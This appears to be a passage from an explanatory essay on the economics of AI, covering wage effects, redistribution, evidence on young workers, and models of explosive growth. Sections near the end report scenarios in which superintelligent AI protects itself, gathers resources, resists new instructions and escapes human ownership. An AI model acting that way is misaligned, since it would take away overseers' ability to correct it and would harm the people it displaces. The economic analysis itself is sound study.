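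Wages do not recover if the other input is fixed in supply, such as land. If the example has 100 units of land instead of capital, the first 100 units of machine labor again cut human wages to 52.9, but no investment brings them back up. With 700 units of machine labor, output is 400, landowners receive 133.3 and human workers receive 33.3, half of what they started with. Scarce land can hurt workers even if factories hardly need it, because workers need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz imagine rich owners taking the homes near a city's center while workers move to the edge and commute.

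### Whether the winners can compensate the losers

In the example with capital, owners gain 19.6 and workers lose 13.8. A government could achieve a Pareto improvement by taxing the owners 13.8 and giving it to the workers. The workers would then be as well off as before, and the owners would keep a gain of 5.8.

Taxes usually distort an economy because people respond by working or investing less. A tax on land cannot have this effect, because the amount of land is fixed. An unexpected tax on the windfall from existing capital cannot either, since its owners have already built it and did nothing to earn the higher return. A tax on new capital could discourage investment, and Korinek and Stiglitz admit that a government may struggle to tell new capital from old. In the example, taxing new capital by mistake would hurt workers too, because wages recover only if investors build more capital.

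Compensation fails if redistribution is too costly. Suppose 40 cents of every dollar taxed is wasted and the machines' income only covers the cost of building them. The government would then have to take 23 from capital owners, more than they gained, to make up the workers' loss of 13.8. Workers would be right to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz say the same of the Luddites, the English textile workers who resisted machinery two centuries ago and received too little compensation for their losses. The two economists conclude that innovators in a democracy would be wise to support redistribution, but that each has an incentive to avoid taxes and leave it to the others.

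When markets work badly, progress can make everybody worse off even if redistribution costs nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is farming before the Great Depression. Better methods drove down crop prices and farm incomes. Farmers could not borrow to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what the cities made, so urban workers lost their jobs as well. This is one of many interpretations of the Depression.

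Korinek and Stiglitz do not claim to know which of these cases describes AI. They think a Pareto improvement is probably possible, because governments can change patents, antitrust rules and schooling as well as taxes. They leave aside the political question of whether governments would do so.

They also argue that compensation is efficient as well as kind, because redistribution does what a perfect insurance market would have done. If people could buy insurance before knowing whether they would be workers or innovators, everybody would want a policy that pays out if a machine replaces them, financed by those who turn out to be innovators. After the invention, money would flow from winners to losers under contracts that all of them had signed freely.

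No such market exists, partly because people would have had to buy the policies before anybody thought AI likely, perhaps generations ago. It is also hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented, and innovators know more than workers about what is coming. Innovators who insured away all their returns would also lose their reason to work hard, although Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have done less if he had known the government would take half of everything he made above $10 billion.

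Governments have different remedies for the innovators' surplus. Part of the surplus covers the cost of inventing, and the rest is what economists call rent, income beyond what was needed to get the work done. Governments can tax rents, enforce competition, or fund research themselves and keep the returns. They can also shorten patents, which gives consumers lower prices sooner but may slow invention. In one of Korinek and Stiglitz's models, a government can instead allow longer patents, which lead to more worker-replacing machines, and compensate workers through a tax on capital. This works only if investors do not cut back much in response.

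The model assumes that wages fall until everybody has a job, which may not happen. Workers who think a pay cut is unfair may put in less effort, so employers keep wages up and hire fewer people. If the market wage fell below the cost of living, people could not survive on it without government support. Unemployment can also rise for a while because jobs disappear faster than workers can retrain or move.

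### Replies from the other contributors

Bessen doubts that automation has to reduce jobs, even in the industry that automates. Agrawal and colleagues quote his examples of textiles, steel and cars, where automation lowered prices and demand rose so much that employment grew. When a machine halves the labor needed for a yard of cloth, the industry needs more workers if people buy more than twice as much cloth. This growth eventually stops because people want only so much cloth. For AI, the effect on jobs will depend on how much more software, advice or medical care people want when prices fall.

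The 19 countries that Autor and Salomons studied gained jobs overall despite losing them in industries with rising productivity. In a sequel, *Is Automation Labor-Displacing?*, they tried to explain where the new jobs came from. According to its abstract, reproduced in the Japanese economics blog post *自動化は労働置換的か* (himaginary, 2018), automation can raise demand in the same industry, in industries that supply it or buy from it, and across the economy as people get richer. They found that these gains made up for the lost jobs but not for the fall in labor's share of income. Both camps can find support in that result, since past automation did not cause mass unemployment but did move income from workers to owners.

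Cowen thought the discussion paid too little attention to consumers. If software makes education and manufactured goods much cheaper, lower prices partly compensate workers who lose a job or take a pay cut. This is a weaker reply to Korinek and Stiglitz than it seems, because they measure wages by the goods those wages can buy, so the fall from 66.7 to 52.9 already includes cheaper goods. Cowen's point still applies to workers who spend more than others on the things AI makes cheaper, but not to rent.

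Cowen also worried about poorer countries. Many of them developed by offering cheap labor to foreign manufacturers, but firms have less reason to go abroad if machines do the work at home. National redistribution cannot fix this, since the US government has little reason to compensate a garment worker in Dhaka. Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia expected AI to move income from medium- and high-skilled workers to business owners.

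Furman called for more AI because he thought slow productivity growth was the larger problem, but he still expected inequality and falling participation in work to need attention. In *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation* (2018), he argues that helping workers adapt is likely to do more good than replacing the safety net with a universal basic income.

Goolsbee, who had also advised Obama, raised three objections to a basic income. It would lead many low-paid people to stop working. It would also take money from the very poor if the budget stayed the same. For example, a program that gives $50 to each of the two neediest people in a group of ten could give everybody only $10. And some recipients would waste the money, then need emergency care or food for their children after the government had abolished the programs that used to help them. The objection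 about work is weaker if AI has already caused high unemployment, and Goolsbee accepted that separating income from work would then be an advantage. He stresses in *Public Policy in an AI Economy* (2018) that the effect on jobs depends on how fast firms adopt AI.

A basic income is popular among people who build AI. In April 2026, Semafor reported that Elon Musk supported regular federal checks and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed a similar idea. Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, called direct payments an "insurance policy", which is close to Korinek and Stiglitz's reasoning.

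Stevenson raises two questions, how to share out income and how people would spend their time, and money would resolve only the first. Korinek and Stiglitz say that if people get meaning from work itself, subsidizing jobs is better than handing out cash. But they point out that most people live meaningful lives in retirement.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compared employment before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

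They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the more exposed group 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. There was no similar gap among experienced workers.

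Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist their own work, as Acemoglu and Restrepo would expect. The paper suggests that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books more easily than knowledge they pick up on the job. If so, firms that stop hiring beginners may later run short of experienced staff.

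Critics offered other explanations. Fortune (2026) lists high interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states another objection. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two Google economists skeptical of the AI explanation, still called the attention to young workers "absolutely salutary" in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026).

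Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that their sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

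Other sources mostly agree that hiring has changed more than total employment. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve study, also found declines only among the young, chiefly because fewer people moved from outside the workforce straight into a job. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations after late 2022. Fewer contracts ended too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was similar to that at other firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear effect on overall employment. It also cites falling demand for freelance writing and translation.

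Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This result and the payroll finding can both be true, because many young people who would once have become programmers may have taken jobs less exposed to AI instead. They would not be unemployed, but they might earn less or use their education less.

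The harm from displacement also depends on who loses a job. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated occupations by workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, many of them clerical and administrative staff, had high exposure and little capacity to adapt. The kind of help with retraining or income that Furman prefers could start with them.

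### Measuring whether new tasks keep pace

AI has created some jobs. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). This comparison makes AI's effect on employment look better than it is, because workers cannot report losing jobs that employers never advertised, and the payroll data suggest that most of the adjustment happens through such unadvertised jobs.

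Total employment is a poor test of whether new tasks are keeping pace with automation, since displaced workers may find jobs at lower pay. Labor's share of income is a better test. If new tasks were falling behind, the labor share would keep falling in the industries that use AI most, without a matching rise elsewhere, and wages would lag behind productivity for years. But the labor share also falls when innovators collect larger rents, so economists would have to check whether it falls at ordinary competitive firms as well as at the companies that sell AI.

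They would also need records of what people do at work. New tasks can appear as new occupations or as new duties in old ones, and standard job categories are slow to reflect either. Payroll data that followed individuals could show whether young people shut out of exposed occupations find work that pays as well and teaches them as much. If they do not, and the gap spreads to workers in their thirties and forties, that would be strong evidence that new tasks are arriving too slowly. Through June 2026, the gap had not spread to those older workers.

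## What the economists said about superintelligence

The evidence on jobs comes from machines that can do only part of what people do, but a few contributors to the 2019 book also asked what would happen if machines surpassed people at everything. Agrawal and colleagues write that this was "not a focal aspect of any chapter". Aghion, Jones and Jones devote nine of their forty-six pages to explosive growth, Korinek and Stiglitz discuss superintelligence in their last section, and Francois and Kahneman discuss it in short comments. These contributors disagree about whether anything would still limit such machines.

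### Growth limited by the hardest tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they divide production into tasks. Any such model has to explain why American growth and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, even though machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. In an earlier model by Joseph Zeira, both should have risen.

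In Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation, new tasks appear as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead use cost disease, William Baumol's observation that sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. Tractors made food cheap, but people did not eat proportionally more of it, so farming shrank as a share of the economy.

In their model, machines do a share β of all tasks. Capital K is spread evenly over those tasks and labor L over the rest, so output is

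Y = [β(K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The authors assume that ρ is negative, which makes tasks poor substitutes for each other, like code and human review. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(β²/K + (1 − β)²/L). With 100 units of labor, it gives these results:

| Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Half | 800 | 356 | 11% |
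| Half | Unlimited | 400 | Close to 0 |
| Three quarters | 800 | 753 | 53% |
| Three quarters | Unlimited | 1,600 | Close to 0 |

When machines do half the tasks, eight times as much capital raises output by only 78 percent. Capital's share of income falls because what machines make becomes so cheap. No amount of capital can raise output above 400, because people still have to do the other half of the tasks. Automating half of the remaining tasks quadruples that limit, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. Growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

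More capital lowers capital's share of income and more automation raises it, so the two effects can balance. In one of the authors' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers keep earning about two thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero. This result requires that automation is slow enough relative to investment and that machines never get better at the tasks they already do. The authors admit that the second assumption is too extreme.

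### Two kinds of explosion

The same approach works for research. If machines take over some research tasks but no more after that, the economy gets a boost but in most cases no lasting increase in growth. If they keep taking over more tasks, growth can be permanently faster even with a fixed number of researchers, who concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

How much faster depends on a number called φ, which measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. It is positive if discoveries make further discoveries easier and negative if they use up the easy ones. If automation makes a fixed group of researchers 2 percent more effective each year, the growth rate of ideas is 2/(1 − φ) percent a year, or 1 percent if φ is −1.

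Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of singularity, both more extreme than faster growth alone. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on any given date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

The first can happen if machines do every task in producing goods and technology keeps improving. Output is then Y = AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the amount of capital. Output grows at a rate of g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of technology, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose technology grows by 2 percent a year, people invest 20 percent of output, capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and A starts at 0.5. The economy grows by 7 percent a year at first and by 17 percent about 35 years later, when A has doubled.

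Output can become infinite in finite time if machines do all the research. New ideas then arrive at the rate K × A^φ, and the condition printed in the chapter is that φ is greater than zero. A simplified version shows why. Suppose technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year, but its growth rate rises in proportion to its level. Technology doubles in 25 years, reaches five times its starting level after 40, and becomes infinite after 50. With steady growth of 2 percent, it would reach 2.7 times its starting level in those 50 years.

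An explosion of this kind can happen without complete automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, which is higher than Aghion and colleagues usually assume, it is enough that σb > (1 − a)(1 − φ). Here a is the automated share of tasks in producing goods, b is the automated share in research, and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. If σ is 1, φ is −2 (meaning ideas are getting much harder to find), and the two automated shares are equal, machines would have to do more than three quarters of both kinds of work.

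The economist Philip Trammell pointed out that once machines do everything, a equals 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so output explodes however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell was evaluating the chapter for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he writes that this "could have been the paper's headline result" but that the authors never quite state it. He thought they played down the most radical cases, possibly because they expected other economists to react badly. The three authors replied that they agreed with all the reviewers' points.

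Trammell also found a wrong step in their proof for partial automation. The copy of the chapter on Charles Jones's website now directs readers to Trammell's correct proof and to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which a note in the margin calls elegant.

### Why growth might not explode

After their examples, Aghion and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Machines may never manage every essential task. Even if they do, good ideas may run out. People now need years of study to reach the frontier of a field, and an AI that can absorb far more knowledge might not have that problem. But if the remaining discoveries are rarer, AI might not help much, because in the paper's analogy a better fisherman "would not change what is in the pond". The same limit could slow AI self-improvement.

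Physical laws are another obstacle. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power plants improved modestly and thermodynamics limits how much better they can get. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. The authors take this as a warning that a superintelligence might advance enormously at cognitive tasks while physical tasks still hold back output. They also allow that it might invent so quickly that physical productivity explodes as well.

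Incentives could also limit growth. The chapter's appendix models each innovation as two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. If new products replace old ones almost at once, nobody earns enough from an invention to pay for the human step, and growth tapers off. This argument fails if machines can do both steps.

Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for the Unjournal, objected that the paper assumes a constant saving rate. Young workers save part of their wages for retirement. If automation moves income from them to older owners of capital who are spending their savings, the economy may invest less, and in some of Benzell's models later generations end up poorer. Lower investment could stall an explosion that depends on accumulating machines.

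Aghion later forecast that AI would raise growth in the near future, but not explosively. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) compared AI with earlier technological revolutions and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. That would leave productivity 8 to 14 percent higher by the end of the decade, far above Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent.

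### A Malthusian race

Korinek and Stiglitz worried more about who would get the resources than about how fast the economy would grow. At the end of their paper, they consider two ways superhuman intelligence might arrive.

In one scenario that Korinek and Stiglitz describe, people enhance themselves with technology. Human intelligence now varies within a narrow range, but it would vary much more if people could buy it. The rich would have to keep buying enhancements because rivals could otherwise overtake them, while everyone else relied on technology that had entered the public domain. Korinek and Stiglitz compare this with health care, which some countries treat as a right and others distribute largely by ability to pay. They want governments to equalize access early, because enhanced people could otherwise pull so far ahead that they would in effect be a separate species.

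In the other scenario, AI systems develop separately from people and pursue their own objectives. A sufficiently intelligent system is likely to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, since all three help with almost any goal. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that people could keep owning such systems if the gap in intelligence became too large, noting that a two-year-old cannot enforce property rights against adults.

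They then apply the theory of Thomas Malthus, who held that population grows until scarce resources stop it. Machines have two advantages in competing for those resources. They are becoming more productive than people, and they are getting cheaper to reproduce, as the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years while human biology hardly changes.

At first people would benefit. Machines would mostly use things like silicon, which few people care about, and would produce a great deal in return. Later they would bid for land and energy. Suppose a family earns 100 and spends 40 on housing, food and power. If its income stays flat and those prices rise by 5 percent a year, they will absorb the entire income in about 19 years. The population could fall without anyone starving if many couples decide they cannot afford the space and education they want for their children.

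Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments could prevent this by halting AI development. Governments might have to halt it well before AI reached human level, and a graduate student in a garage might still build a superhuman AI. That scenario is less plausible in 2026, because training a leading model takes so many chips, and governments can trace those more easily than a lone programmer. But as algorithms improve, controlling chips would gradually become less effective.

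Their alternative is to limit people's right to sell land and other scarce resources to AI systems. Owners would be tempted to sell because machines could earn more from the resources and so would pay more for them, and because people may be less patient than machines. Since energy is used up, people would need permanent rights to a supply of it, or an income that rises with its price. The result would be a kind of human "reservation" in an economy run by machines.

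A ban on selling land would protect only people who own some, so governments would have to distribute land rights first. A bigger problem is that the plan assumes machines will respect property law, as Korinek and Stiglitz concede in a footnote. They suggest earlier that people could not enforce ownership of superintelligent machines, and enforcing land ownership against those machines might be just as hard.

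Korinek and Stiglitz discuss AI wiping out humanity only in another footnote. It gives Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is designed to make as many paperclips as possible and could get useful raw materials from human bodies. They then assume that the social and economic system survives.

### Who sets the machines' goals

Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, assumes that machines have become better than people at every task, including invention, and first asks who will own them. Societies usually tolerate large fortunes because the prospect of one encourages people to innovate. Once machines do the inventing, Francois argues, governments can share out the profits without slowing growth. He fears that countries with low taxes and strong property rights, which are the most likely to build such machines, will be the worst at sharing. He is probably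 too optimistic about growth, because somebody still has to invest in chips and power plants, and a tax that discouraged this would slow growth unless the government invested instead.

Francois also thinks people would still have work to do, because they would have to decide the machines' goals. Suppose a society tells its machines in 2035 to maximize human welfare, and by 2050 most people have come to care about other mammals as much as themselves. Somebody has to find out what the machines are doing, explain it to voters and change the instructions. The machines cannot decide to change their goals themselves, since they are still following the ones set in 2035.

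No formula could permanently settle the choice of goals, either. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining everyone's rankings into one can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. Francois concludes that choosing goals would remain a political job, and that it would occupy more people in societies that gave more people a say.

His whole argument depends on the assumption that engineers will have found ways to shut down machines that turn against human welfare. Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines to protect themselves and their goals. Such a machine has a reason to resist new instructions in 2050, and voters' preferences would then matter only if somebody could enforce them.

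Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, saw no reason to think that anything people do is beyond AI. He said the brain is a computer made of meat, with "no magic there". AI was also progressing faster than forecast. Experts had expected a machine to need ten years to beat the best players of the board game Go, and it took a fraction of that. When LeCun said people would always prefer emotional contact with other people, Kahneman replied that many old people might prefer care from a friendly robot to care from their own children.

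Kahneman rejected the editors' view that judgment, or deciding how much outcomes are worth, is a task for people. People are noisy, in that they give different answers to the same question on different days. In studies of clinicians, a simple equation that imitated each clinician's judgments predicted outcomes better than the clinician did, because it left out the noise. Kahneman thought a program given a record of a person's choices could likewise choose better for that person than the person could.

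This is good evidence that machines can apply a person's values more consistently. It is weaker evidence that they can supply the values, because the program learns them from the person's past choices. The evidence also doesn't settle whose values should prevail when people disagree, which was the problem Francois raised.

### The organizers' new question

In 2017 the organizers expected AI to spread the way the internet had. For the Stanford workshop of September 18 and 19, 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked authors to suppose that transformative AI might arrive within a few years and to work out what would follow. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft funded the workshop, according to NBER.

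*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges". Growth, innovation and income distribution were familiar from the 2017 conference. The list now also includes safety risks, decision-making power, geoeconomics, information flows, human well-being and the transition to transformative AI.

The same three economists edited the papers from the workshop as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which the University of Chicago Press published in 2026. Twelve of its chapter authors had also written for the 2019 book. Benjamin Jones returns to the automation of research. Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed" is about work and growth once artificial general intelligence exists, and Stevenson asks what there is to fear in such a world. Charles Jones writes about how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk,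 and Chevalier responds to his chapter. In the 2019 book, Korinek and Stiglitz had mentioned that risk only in a footnote, and Francois had assumed it would not arise.

The editors' starting point has also changed. Their introduction to the 2026 volume describes a move from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is "easily reproducible and abundant". In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) asks what economics can say if AI and robots do every human task more cheaply than people can.

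### Bottlenecks against full substitution

Whether growth explodes depends on whether a few tasks will always need people, or will at least stay hard to improve. Even if such bottlenecks last and rule out infinite output, they could leave room for an economy thousands of times larger. In the example above, output cannot exceed 400 when machines do half the tasks, but the limit is one million when they do 99 percent. Reaching that limit would take an immense amount of capital, which would take time to build.

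In an essay on AI and cost disease, Coey (2025) similarly argues that AI could transform large parts of the economy and make people much better off even if aggregate growth is slow. The useful question is therefore how far productivity will rise in each sector. It is also more informative to know how soon machines will take over the remaining tasks than whether they will ever take over the last one.

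Production and research could be automated at different times. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue that fully automating production would sharply raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. Robots able to run a factory, a mine and a building site could therefore matter more for growth than an AI that improves its own code.

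In software, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it. This corresponds to a ρ of −3, a tighter bottleneck than the −1 in the example above. But the estimate comes from a period when people still did the later stages, so it cannot show whether machines will take them over.
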